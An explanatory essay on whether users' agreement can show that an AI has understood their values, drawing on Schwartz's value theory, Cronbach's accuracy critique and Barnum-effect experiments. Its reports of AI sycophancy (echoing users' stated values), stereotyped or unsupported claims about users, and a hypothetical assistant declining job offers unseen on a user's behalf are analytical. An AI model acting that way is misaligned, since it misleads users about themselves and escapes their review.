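# Can people reliably judge whether an AI has understood their values?

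## What it means for an AI to understand someone's values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can keep records of their users across conversations and use those records to describe what a user cares about. The usual way to check such a description is to ask the user whether it is correct. How reliable that check is depends on what would make the description correct and on what leads users to say it is.

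Ruth, an invented user, is an insurance claims adjuster. For several months she has talked to an AI assistant most evenings about her manager, her daughter's school and the furniture workshop she would like to open. One evening she asks it what matters most to her. The assistant answers that she puts independence before security, and she replies, "That's exactly right."

### Values, preferences and beliefs

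A value is something a person treats as important across many situations. The best-known account of values is that of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines them as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, separate values from two things people easily confuse with them: a belief is what someone takes to be true, and a preference is what she selects over something else. (Schwartz himself calls values a kind of belief, but he means beliefs about what is worth pursuing, bound up with emotion.)

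Ruth believes that her employer will cut staff next year, and she prefers the early shift to the late one. Neither the belief nor the preference is a value, though a value may explain the preference. She might like the early shift because it leaves her afternoons free to work on furniture, or because she expects the late shift to be cut first. The same preference can come from two opposed values, which is a large part of why values are hard to infer from behaviour.

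Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbours support each other and values on opposite sides conflict. Independence is part of the value he calls self-direction. Security is on the opposite side, next to conformity and tradition. The assistant's claim about Ruth is therefore about whether she puts independence or security first when she cannot have both. She may still care a good deal about each.

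The usual measure of people's values is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as a woman who thinks it is important to be creative and do things her own way, and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that researchers use Schwartz's model of values more than any other, and that this questionnaire performs best among the measures of that model. A newer version has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 narrower values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it measured those values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

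To calculate the scores, the researcher averages the three answers for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items, because some people rate nearly everything as important. Say Ruth answers 5, 5 and 6 on the items about freedom of action, 5, 5 and 5 on those about personal security, and 4.6 on average overall. Her scores are 0.73 for independence and 0.40 for security, so independence does come first, but only because she answered one item one point higher.

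The questionnaire is a form of self-report, anything a person says about herself, including her rating of how well a description fits her. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, concedes that such answers could be lip service and says researchers must therefore show that the answers relate to what people do.

### How a language model arrives at a value inference

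A value inference is an AI's estimate of what a person values, drawn from conversation, choices or other records. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system first extracts facts the user has stated, which products call memory, and then draws conclusions the user never stated. For example, from the memory "Ruth wants to open a workshop", the system might infer that "Ruth puts independence before security", based on what the model has learned about people who want to open workshops.

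An AI that stores memories about a user selects what to record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real users' ChatGPT accounts and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without a detectable request. About half contained psychological information. Of those, 73 percent recorded desires, which include preferences and goals, while 11 percent recorded beliefs, which include values. Most entries stayed close to the user's words, but some went beyond them. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess, although the user could have been buying a present.

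Developers can also instruct a model to infer general traits from a conversation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes an instruction that tells the model to read a conversation and list the user's attributes exhaustively, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The model must include speculative attributes at low confidence and phrase every attribute as a stable, general aspect of the person, so it can turn one evening's complaint about a manager into a trait.

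Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, give the most explicit recipe for values. Their system works on a person's chats with friends, family and colleagues. It starts a new conversation wherever the messages pause for two hours, and a language model then rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on Schwartz's ten values, with a separate code for "no data" so that silence about a value does not count as opposition to it. The model also scores from 0 to 100 how revealing the conversation is as a whole, and how clearly each value appears in it. A rating's weight in the final average is

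(0.2 + 0.8 × revealingness / 100) × clarity / 100.

Suppose Ruth tells a friend at length why she wants to work for herself, and the model gives self-direction a 5, with revealingness 90 and clarity 80, for a weight of 0.74. A chat about lunch gets a 2, with revealingness 10 and clarity 30, for a weight of 0.08. The weighted average is about 4.7, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Koo and colleagues chose the 0.8 in the formula because pilot users found the resulting profiles closer to their own understanding of their relationships, so users' sense of fit had shaped the system before anyone evaluated it.

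An assistant could also ask the user directly about her values. Yun and colleagues chose not to do this. Their 20 participants chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, whose instructions were to be friendly and curious and did not mention values. A model then predicted how each participant would answer the 57-item questionnaire. An assistant could also use ratings. If Ruth gives a thumbs-up to an answer that urged her to quit, that is a clue to her values, though she may only have liked the tone.

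However an AI infers someone's values, part of the inference may have no basis. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment. Between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims about the users were stereotypes or had no basis in the facts. A separate model judged the claims, and it marked a claim as unsupported even if it happened to match the user's hidden profile. That rule suits the study's purpose, but it means the figures measure whether claims were supported, not whether they were true. An assistant can be right about Ruth by luck, or wrong about her despite good evidence if what she chose to talk about was unrepresentative.

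### What the assistant could be right about

An AI that says "Ruth puts independence before security" could be describing what she says she values, what her choices show, or what she would endorse after reflection. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

On what she says, it is right. Her chats are full of the workshop, and her questionnaire would agree, if narrowly.

Her choices suggest the opposite. She has held the same salaried job for nine years, has twice turned down a friend's offer of a partnership, and keeps eight months' wages in savings. Such a gap is not unusual. In Schwartz's data on 2,849 adults around Rome, stated values predicted votes in the 2001 Italian election better than personality traits did, but the strongest single correlation was −0.28, which leaves most of the variation in votes unexplained. The link is clearer when two opposed values are considered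 together. In a money-sharing game with 90 students in Israel, 87 percent of those who rated benevolence high and power low cooperated, compared with 35 to 43 percent in every other group.

Still, choices are imperfect evidence of values. Ruth has a daughter to support, and Schwartz points out that dependent children keep parents from pursuing some things they value. Her nine years in the job might show what she puts first, or only what her circumstances allowed. Circumstances can also change people's values. People tend to care more about what they can readily attain, but they care more about security when they lack it. The rumour of staff cuts may be changing Ruth's priorities while the assistant is describing them.

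One of Yun's participants showed this gap between words and conduct. She rated how much she cared for nature at 5 out of 6, while the model rated it at 2 based on her chats. After reading the model's reasons, she thought the distinction was fair, because she did care but was not doing much about it. Whether the model made an error depends on whether its score was meant to describe how much she cared or how much she acted on it.

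Considered endorsement is the agreement a person keeps after information, counterarguments and time to reflect. Suppose Ruth works out what the workshop would earn, talks to someone whose business failed, and hears the best case for staying where she is. She might decide that her caution was mostly habit and that independence does come first. She might equally decide that security comes first while her daughter is at home. Reflection may add something because, according to Schwartz (2022), values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions and do so mainly when the options set one cherished value against another. Ruth has never had to sign the lease, and nobody, including her, knows yet what she would conclude.

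Which of these matters depends on the task. The assistant needs to know what she says if it is drafting a letter in her voice, and her pattern of choices if it is forecasting whether she will sign. Her considered answer seems the right one to use for advice about her life, but it is the hardest to get.

A person's values may also have no single order. Koo and colleagues treat the values a person shows in each relationship as a separate profile, none more authentic than another. Given only the value scores of an unseen conversation, a simple classifier picked the right relationship 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for guessing, so the differences between relationships are real, though not large. The assistant has seen only how Ruth talks to an assistant late in the evening, and it has helped shape those conversations. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a study of chats from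 February 2025, found that the company's model Claude was disproportionately likely to repeat values that the user had expressed. The researchers could not tell how much of this was appropriate and how much was sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they like to hear. If Ruth mentioned freedom and the assistant repeated it back to her for months, her chats may overstate how much she values it.

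### Feeling understood and being understood

When Ruth says "exactly right", she is reporting felt understanding, her sense that someone or something has understood her. Accuracy is how well the value inference matches a criterion, an independent standard that researchers also call ground truth. A person can feel understood when the inference is inaccurate, or not feel understood when it is accurate. Yun and colleagues make the same distinction between perceived and actual alignment, and warn that a persuasive explanation can sway a user's judgement regardless of the model's fidelity.

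Their study contains a case close to Ruth's. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 on the questionnaire. The model gave him a 2, with the explanation that he didn't think about the subject, which had never come up in his chats. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model's score was three points off his questionnaire answer but right according to his later verdict. Both are self-reports by the same man on the same item, and he gave the second after reading the model's argument.

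Koo and colleagues argue that the user is the best judge available, since outsiders lack the history behind a private conversation and should not be reading it. The argument has force, but users can judge without seeing the system's answer first. In their own study, 18 participants stated how their values differed between relationships before they saw any output, so the output could not have persuaded them to agree. Excluding neutral answers, the direction they gave matched the system's in 71.2 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found, so the figure does not extend to subtle ones.

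Ruth's verdict is reliable only if it would differ depending on whether the assistant was right or wrong. If the assistant had instead told her that she puts security before independence, citing the nine years, the savings and the partnership she refused, she might have called that exactly right as well. In that case, her agreement would not help establish which description is true. A user who rejects every description is no more informative. Ruth's sincerity and confidence do not settle the matter, because it depends on how she would have answered the description she did not get, which a single conversation cannot reveal. Reliability also depends on which claim she is judging, since people have only [limited insight into their own values](#) and may be better able to confirm what they say than what they do.

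### Where the user's verdict counts

AI products routinely ask users to rate responses. The data that ChatGPT users can export includes the responses they have rated, and developers can train later models on such ratings. But a rating seldom records what the user approved of. Ruth's thumbs-up could mean that the description was true, kind, or well timed.

In a questionnaire, Yun asked participants directly to rate the statement that a graph drawn from their chats "accurately represented my values", and the average rating was 3.95 out of 5. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The users reacted with curiosity more often than distress, and felt discomfort mainly when an inference seemed to misrepresent them or went beyond the use they expected. Both studies set out to learn how people experience such inferences, and users' own reports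 are the right evidence for that. The 3.95 average is only weak evidence of how accurate the graphs were.

The stakes are highest when users decide which tasks to hand over to an AI. Yun and colleagues asked participants to imagine the AI answering their email and to say what they would not let it do. Monteiro's participants said they would be much less comfortable with other companies' applications acting on inferences about them than with the chatbot's own provider using the same inferences. Ruth, who found the description exactly right, might let the assistant deal with messages from recruiters. It would then turn down permanent posts with good pensions, and she would never see the offers that might have made her doubt the description.

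## How much a user's agreement can prove

Ruth's "exactly right" is evidence for the assistant's description only so far as people agree more often with right descriptions than with wrong ones.

### How far agreement should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the share of right descriptions that people approve, divided by the false approval rate, which is how often they accept a description that is wrong or says nothing specific about them. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the description was right before the user answered gives the odds afterwards:

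odds after agreement = odds before × (approval rate for right descriptions / false approval rate)

Suppose the assistant's description of Ruth was as likely to be right as wrong, and that users approve 90 percent of right descriptions and 80 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 right descriptions and 100 wrong ones, users would approve 90 and 80, so 90 of the 170 approved descriptions would be right. Ruth's agreement therefore raises the probability that the description is right only from 0.5 to 0.53. If users approved only 20 of the wrong ones, 90 of the 110 approved descriptions would be right, and her agreement would raise the probability to 0.82.

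Users approve accurate descriptions equally often in both cases. The cases differ only in how often users approve inaccurate ones. A company that records only whether users liked their descriptions cannot measure this difference, because it does not know which descriptions were inaccurate.

When people agree with nearly everything, their objections are stronger evidence than their agreement. At the rates above, users accept 90 of every 100 right descriptions and 80 of every 100 wrong ones, so they reject 10 right ones and 20 wrong ones. If Ruth rejected a description, the probability that it was right would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas her agreement raises it only to 0.53.

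Asking Ruth about more descriptions adds limited evidence. It would take 13 approvals with a ratio of 1.125 to match one approval with a ratio of 4.5, even if all 13 were independent. If Ruth approves because she likes the assistant's tone, she will approve all 13 for the same reason, and together they will count for little more than one.

The starting probability matters too. If 80 percent of the assistant's descriptions are right before anyone asks the user, then with the same weak ratio of 1.125, 82 percent of the approved ones are right. This matches the earlier 0.82, but here the user's approval raised the probability by only about two percentage points.

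The false approval rate also depends on how the description is wrong. Ruth would presumably reject a description of herself as hungry for power more readily than one that swaps her top two values. A rate from an experiment therefore applies to the kind of wrong description the experimenters used. An assistant's mistakes are likely to be plausible, since it builds its descriptions from the user's own words.

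Users' ratings can be weak evidence that an AI has understood their values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire on whether an AI system seems to share its user's values. Eight items concern understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". To check the scale, the researchers showed people a good or a bad version of a system. The good travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, while the bad one planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Ratings of understanding differed by only 0.45 standard deviations. For a self-driving car that made a left turn either carefully or riskily, the difference was 0.24.

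If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a rating above the midpoint is about 1.4 times as likely for the good travel assistant as for the bad one, and 1.2 times as likely for the careful car as for the risky one. Such a rating raises the probability that the system is the good one from 0.5 to 0.59 for the travel assistant and to 0.55 for the car. The five items on what the system did separated the versions better, with differences of 0.96 and 0.81 standard deviations. This is partly by design, since the scenarios changed the systems' conduct more directly than their apparent understanding. The participants were also judging scenarios they watched or read, not descriptions of themselves. Still, picking the wrong country lowered the travel assistant's ratings for understanding surprisingly little.

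### Cronbach's criticism of accuracy scores

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing which descriptions were right, which is harder to score than it looks. In the early 1950s, psychologists measured "empathy" by asking one person to fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person would, then comparing the result with the other person's own answers. Lee Cronbach showed in a technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), that this score mixes several abilities. He published the argument in a journal the following year.

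Suppose an AI predicts how a thousand users will answer Schwartz's values questionnaire. Its predictions may be too high or too low overall, which Cronbach called elevation. They may also be right or wrong about which users give high ratings to everything (differential elevation), whether people in general rate benevolence above power (stereotype accuracy), and which users care more about power than other users do (differential accuracy). Whether the AI has understood a particular user's values is mostly a question about differential accuracy, but the AI can get a good overall score without it. Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each respondent's own average, removes elevation but not stereotype accuracy.

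Cronbach illustrated this with eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell University, who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. They were good at predicting which answers were typical, and their predicted averages correlated with the real averages at above 0.7. They were generally poor at predicting who would answer higher than whom, and their accuracy at this varied from question to question. Each applicant was consistent, however, in how much they expected people to differ, and this habit largely accounted for scores that looked like a stable talent for judging people. Cronbach himself said that data from eight people could only illustrate the point.

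He also cited an experiment by Lorge and Diamond, whose judges estimated what share of people would pass each item on an ability test. The worst judges' estimates correlated with the actual shares at 0.56. After the experimenters told them how difficult a few items were, but nothing about any individual, the correlation rose to 0.73, the same as the best judges had achieved without help.

His algebra has a less obvious consequence: a judge with some real insight into individuals can do worse than a judge with none. If the judge gets the overall average right, the mean squared error is

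s² + S² − 2rsS

where S is how much people really differ, s is how much the judge's predictions differ, and r is the correlation between the two. The error is smallest when s equals r times S. Take IQ, where S is about 16 points, and a judge whose guesses correlate with the truth at 0.4. If the guesses vary as widely as real IQs do, the typical error is 17.5 points. Guessing the average for everybody brings it down to 16. The judge can do better than that, with an error of 14.7, but only by keeping the guesses within a narrow band around the average.

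So an assistant that makes bold claims about Ruth on thin evidence may be less accurate than one that describes every user the same way, even if that evidence is somewhat informative. A developer who scores assistants by their total error rewards them for describing each user as close to average.

### Taking out the average person

Psychologists now usually separate the two kinds of knowledge. Normative accuracy is how well a description matches the average person's profile. Distinctive accuracy is how well it captures the ways in which someone differs from that average. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, set out the distinction for comparing profiles, and Jeremy Biesanz, another psychologist, built it into a statistical model of how people judge each other. The basic calculation is to subtract the average profile from both profiles and correlate what remains:

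distinctive accuracy = correlation of (user − average) with (AI's estimate − average)

Tomas, another invented user, runs his late father's print shop and plays the organ at his parish church. An assistant tells him that he cares about the people close to him, likes to make his own decisions and isn't impressed by status. On a six-point scale, the scores might look like this:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Tradition |
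|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Tomas | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| AI's estimate | 5.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Tomas minus average | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| AI's estimate minus average | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The AI's estimate has a high correlation with Tomas's scores, 0.86, but the average person's scores correlate with his at 0.88, so the AI would have done slightly better by using those. The distinctive correlation is −0.78. Tomas cares more about tradition than most people and less about going his own way, and the AI estimated the opposite on both.

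Tomas might well accept the description anyway. His four values come in the same order as the average person's, and the AI has that order right. But it overestimates how much more he values self-direction than tradition. The average person puts self-direction 1.6 points above tradition. The AI puts the gap at 1.9 points for Tomas, when it is actually 0.2. If he asks whether to sell the shop and move abroad, the AI will treat the choice as easy, though he finds it very hard.

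The −0.78 exaggerates how wrong the AI is, because a correlation ignores the size of the differences. The AI's estimates never differ from the average by more than 0.2 points. If it had given Tomas 4.8 for self-direction and 3.3 for tradition, the distinctive correlation would have risen to 0.47, but the raw one only to 0.91. Four values are too few for a stable correlation, so researchers use longer questionnaires and many people. Even then, people's inconsistency in answering the same question twice limits how high the correlation can go.

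Biesanz's model deals with the problem of size by using both the average profile and the person's distinctive profile to predict the judge's ratings. *Who Did I Swipe On?* (Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson, 2025) used it to study how well strangers judged 180 online daters from their dating profiles. Fitting the same kind of equation to Tomas's scores gives a weight of 1.09 for the average profile and −0.12 for his distinctive profile. These weights seem a fairer summary than −0.78, since they suggest that the AI described the average person and captured almost nothing distinctive about Tomas.

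Real language models can also approximate the average person's answers before they have any information about a particular user. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and value, and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real respondents. With no information about the respondents, the models' answers correlated with each person's at 0.34 to 0.60 on average, depending on the model. (Some of this correlation may come from the format, since everyone tends to give higher numbers on questions with longer answer scales.) OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 without personal information and 0.613 when given each person's age, education, occupation and other details. Anyone who saw only the second score would overestimate how much the model had learned about these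 individuals, since it scored almost as high without any information about them.

The small gain came with a tendency towards answers typical of the person's group. In 81 percent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with the personal details were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. A random member of the same group would be closer about 50 percent of the time. Zhong and colleagues reasonably call this stereotyping, but by Cronbach's algebra a sensible judge with so little information would do the same.

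They also tried replacing the personal details with a conversation about careers or investments, in which another model played the user. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre, and the 81 percent fell to 32 percent, averaged over the two topics. These answers were less stereotyped but no closer to the person's own. Their correlation with the person's answers fell to 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than with no information.

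Given these results, researchers who want to find out whether a model has learned anything about Ruth in particular need to subtract the average for people like her. If they subtract the average for everyone, a model that knows only how parents with office jobs tend to answer will appear to know something distinctive about her.

Scores that count near misses as matches have the same weakness as raw correlations. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), most of the models' estimates on a ten-item personality questionnaire came within one point of people's own answers more than 70 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was mostly below 0.10. Kappa usually counts only exact matches, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the models. However, the correlations were also weak, at most 0.27 for the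 best-performing model.

### What a high average rating leaves open

A researcher who has only an average rating can't do any of these calculations. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model then estimated five personality traits for each person from the transcripts. The participants also took a standard questionnaire and rated the accuracy of both sets of results, giving each an average of about 4 out of 5. The researchers count this as a promising sign for the AI.

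That 4 is hard to interpret because nobody rated a set of results that was wrong. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average, so a description can score that high without containing any information specific to the person. The two sets of results in Matšenas and colleagues' study agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.58. On agreeableness, the AI's scores differed significantly from the questionnaire's, yet participants rated the two about equally accurate. The ratings would look roughly like this if participants accepted whatever they saw, but also if each method were partly right.

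The same goes for the average of 3.95 out of 5 that Yun's participants gave their value graphs. To interpret such a number, researchers need to know how the same people would rate a description that isn't theirs. That description could be another user's, a generic one or a deliberately false one, as long as the raters don't know which is which. Yun and colleagues used comparisons of this kind in another part of their study, with answers written for an opposite person and for a random one.

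The other figure to look for is the correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of the descriptions they rated. Suppose five users get descriptions with distinctive accuracies of −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If they give ratings of 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, the average is 4.4 and the correlation with accuracy is zero. If they give 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the average is still 4.4 but the correlation is 0.87. If a company reports only the average, readers can't know whether its users can tell good descriptions from bad ones.

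This correlation can also mislead. If all the descriptions are about equally accurate, it will be close to zero however perceptive the users are, so a good study deliberately includes some inaccurate ones. The correlation also reflects differences in how generously people rate. In Matšenas and colleagues' study, participants who found the questionnaire accurate tended to find the AI accurate too. Having each person rate several descriptions of varying accuracy avoids this problem. Sample size matters too, since with 33 people a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard.

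Choosing a criterion for accuracy is a harder problem. If the criterion is the user's own questionnaire, then both it and her rating of the AI's description depend on how she sees herself. Suppose Ruth mistakenly believes that she puts independence first. She will mark it high on the questionnaire and approve a description that says so. Her answers will correlate, so she will look like a good judge even though the description is wrong.

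### Whether knowing the average person counts as understanding

One could object that subtracting the average discards useful information, because much of what Ruth needs an assistant to understand is true of nearly everyone. For example, she cares more about her daughter than about status, and an assistant that didn't assume so would be useless to her.

*A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016), a review of research on personality profiles, cites work by Rogers and Biesanz showing that people differ reliably in how well they know which traits are common and in how well they use that knowledge to judge others. Cronbach thought that a teacher who knows little about a pupil should teach the way that suits the typical pupil. He cited Gage's finding that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying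 to describe the individual. In Tomas's case, too, the plain average profile was more accurate than the AI, with squared errors adding up to 1.05 compared with the AI's 1.50.

Knowing about the average person makes an assistant more useful, but it doesn't make a user's agreement a better test of whether the assistant understands them. An assistant that knew only the average would describe everyone in much the same way, and most people could truthfully accept the description. Their agreement would show that people are alike in many ways, but not whether the assistant had learned anything from months of talking to Ruth.

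Agreement with the average profile is also hard to interpret because that profile is flattering. On average, people describe themselves as more friendly than lazy. Among Jiwa and colleagues' online daters, the average self-description correlated with the socially desirable one at 0.94, so the researchers could not separate the two and concentrated on distinctive agreement. Borkenau and Leising report that people use more typical terms to describe themselves when they have higher self-esteem, and to describe others when they like them. An assistant that falls back on the average is therefore likely to flatter the user, and she may be agreeing with the flattery. These findings concern personality traits, and values may differ somewhat, though benevolence is both a common value and a pleasant one to be told you have.

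The defender still has a point about users who are typical. Subtracting the average from such a person's profile leaves mostly noise, and an AI that correctly describes her as typical gets no credit. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, note that a judge can match the average profile either by relying on what people are generally like or by noticing how typical this person is. Both produce the same score. It makes sense, then, to report normative and distinctive accuracy side by side.

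How someone's descriptions of a person change over time helps to show whether they know that person or only people in general. Borkenau and Leising describe a study by Biesanz, West and Millevoi in which people who had known someone longer gave descriptions that were less like the average person and captured more of what was distinctive about the one they knew. Biesanz and Human found a similar effect of trying harder in *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* (2010). They showed people videos of strangers and told some viewers to form the most accurate impression they could. Those viewers' descriptions had higher distinctive accuracy and resembled the average person less. If an assistant is getting to know Ruth, its descriptions of her should change in the same way between its first week and its sixth month, and a researcher could check for this without asking her whether she feels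 understood.

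## Experiments with descriptions that fit almost anyone

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how readily people approve a description that contains nothing specific to them. They mostly use Barnum descriptions, which are general enough that most people accept them as accurate. An AI that had learned nothing about Ruth could write one, so these experiments give a first estimate of the false approval rate.

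### Forer's experiment

A nightclub graphologist once told the psychologist Forer that handwriting analysis must be scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how he demonstrated this by giving all the students in his introductory psychology class the same personality sketch.

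The 39 students filled in Forer's questionnaire, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers hobbies, reading and the secret hopes of one's ideal person. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. He handed the sketches out on the day of a quiz, so the students were sitting two seats apart and could not compare them.

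They then rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, averaging 4.26. If a 4 or a 5 counts as approval, the false approval rate was 87 percent. Even if people approved every description that did contain something specific to them, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.87, or 1.15. With descriptions this general, a user's agreement would raise the probability that the AI had told her something specific from 0.5 to at most 0.53.

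Some students may have given high marks out of politeness, since they were rating their teacher's test on sheets with their names on them. But other researchers have found similar results in other settings. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin gave 2,269 psychology students a fake online test. Eighty-five percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

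Those students were rating the test, but Forer also asked them to rate the sketch itself. Students who accepted more of the statements as true tended to rate the sketch higher, but their rating of the test did not depend on how many they accepted. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the test a 4. Similarly, a user might trust an assistant's ability to read people while disagreeing with much of what it has told her.

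Forer also had the students mark each statement true, false or uncertain. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average, and only two students accepted all of them. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, so at least 14 of them gave full marks to a sketch containing a statement they had marked false or uncertain. Forer concluded that people make more mistakes when they judge a sketch as a whole than when they judge it statement by statement, so a product that collects one thumbs-up for a whole profile is using the less reliable method.

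Three weeks after revealing the trick, he told the students he had erased the names from their sheets and asked them to write down their ratings again from memory. Of the 32 who were present, 16 had originally given the sketch a 5. Eight of those now remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. So it is probably unwise to ask people afterwards how much an empty description fooled them.

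### Why the statements are hard to reject

Forer compared such statements to saying that someone has two eyes, which is true of all vertebrates and so cannot tell one from another. He thought most psychological traits were like this, because nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree. People differ in how strong each trait is, both relative to their other traits and compared with other people, so a statement that mentions a trait without saying how strong it is fits almost anyone.

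For example, 38 of the 39 students marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. The statement doesn't specify how critical, so anyone who can remember one harsh thought about themselves has grounds to accept it. Another statement described the student as at times "extroverted, affable, sociable" and at other times "introverted, wary, reserved". One student rejected it, which makes sense only for someone who is never outgoing or never reserved.

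Two of the statements are close to the question about Ruth. 28 students accepted "Security is one of your major goals in life", and 37 accepted that they become "dissatisfied when hemmed in by restrictions and limitations". At least 26 must therefore have accepted both, although the two statements appeal to values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Most people want some of both, so this isn't a contradiction. But if an assistant told Ruth that she needs freedom and also needs to feel safe, she could truthfully agree, and neither of them would have learned which she puts first.

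The students did not accept every statement. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and only 18 that their sexual adjustment had presented problems. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research up to then, disputes the common view that people who accept these sketches are gullible. The statements do fit, and the person has nothing to compare them with. Few people would agree that they have one brown eye and one grey. On this view, which seems right, the students' mistake was to conclude from true statements that the test had revealed something about them.

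Forer gave nobody a genuine sketch, so his experiment cannot show whether the students would have recognised one. The same is true of most experiments with Barnum descriptions. They measure only false acceptance, the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and only for very general text. People may well be better at rejecting a description that is specific and wrong. Dickson and Kelly cite work by Dana and Fouke in which people often had no trouble telling true feedback from false when it was specific. They also cite Marks and Kammann, who noted that students would accept even specific, inaccurate feedback to some extent.

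### What raises acceptance

Telling people that a description is about them makes them more likely to accept it. In experiments, C. R. Snyder and colleagues gave all participants the same sketch, but told some that it was for them personally and others that it was generally true of people. Hyman (1977), in *Cold Reading*, gives typical ratings of 3 to 4 out of 5 for the general version and around 4.5 for the personal one. Dickson and Kelly found several replications and two studies with no significant difference, though the results of those two mostly leaned the same way. When an assistant answers "what matters most to me?", it always presents the description as being about the user personally.

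People also accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. Only one study in the review found no difference, and it had judges score the participants' comments. Two later studies that asked participants for ratings found the usual preference. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found a similar pattern with AI. Positive predictions seemed more valid and more personal to users, although the researcher had invented them. The reason for this preference is less clear. People may like the compliment, but making a statement more flattering also changes how many people it is true of.

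In the 1950s, the psychologist Ray Hyman tested several ways of composing personality sketches with his students at Harvard. He started with statements that at least 80 percent of students endorsed, then had other students rate how desirable and how common each trait was. The most acceptable sketches were about three-quarters desirable traits that seemed particular to the reader and one-quarter undesirable traits that seemed common. They worked better than pure flattery, apparently because the undesirable traits made the rest plausible. A mild criticism in an AI's description is therefore weak evidence that the AI is being candid.

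The sources disagree about how much the assessor's authority affects whether people accept a description. According to Hyman, people will accept even inaccurate readings from someone with prestige. Dickson and Kelly conclude that the assessor's status matters only when the description is unfavourable. In one of the experiments they review, students tested their friends, admitted to having little experience and gave them a Barnum sketch. The friends rated it 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment in which a psychologist delivered the sketch.

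One of Hyman's experiments may explain part of the disagreement. He gave students the same sketch but told half of them that it came from an astrologer and half that it came from a new test, the Harvard Basic Personality Profile. Both groups were equally likely to accept the individual statements. The group that believed in the test rated the whole sketch higher because they thought it described them uniquely. The astrology group said that such general remarks would fit anyone. So a source's prestige may affect what people conclude from the statements more than which statements they think are true.

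Participants in this early research rated a sketch about the same whether it was printed or handwritten, and whether a computer or a psychologist had supposedly analysed their test. They had never talked to the computer, so the finding may not extend to an assistant someone has confided in for months. In an experiment by Merrens and Richards, participants gave a sketch better ratings for accuracy and depth after a short questionnaire than after a long one.

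Researchers have found no consistent difference between men and women in how readily they accept Barnum sketches. The evidence on training is mixed. Senior psychology majors rated the sketches lower than younger students did, but personnel managers accepted them as readily as college students. People with a strong need for social approval accept favourable sketches more readily than others do, and unfavourable ones less readily, so a high rating can reflect the user as much as the description.

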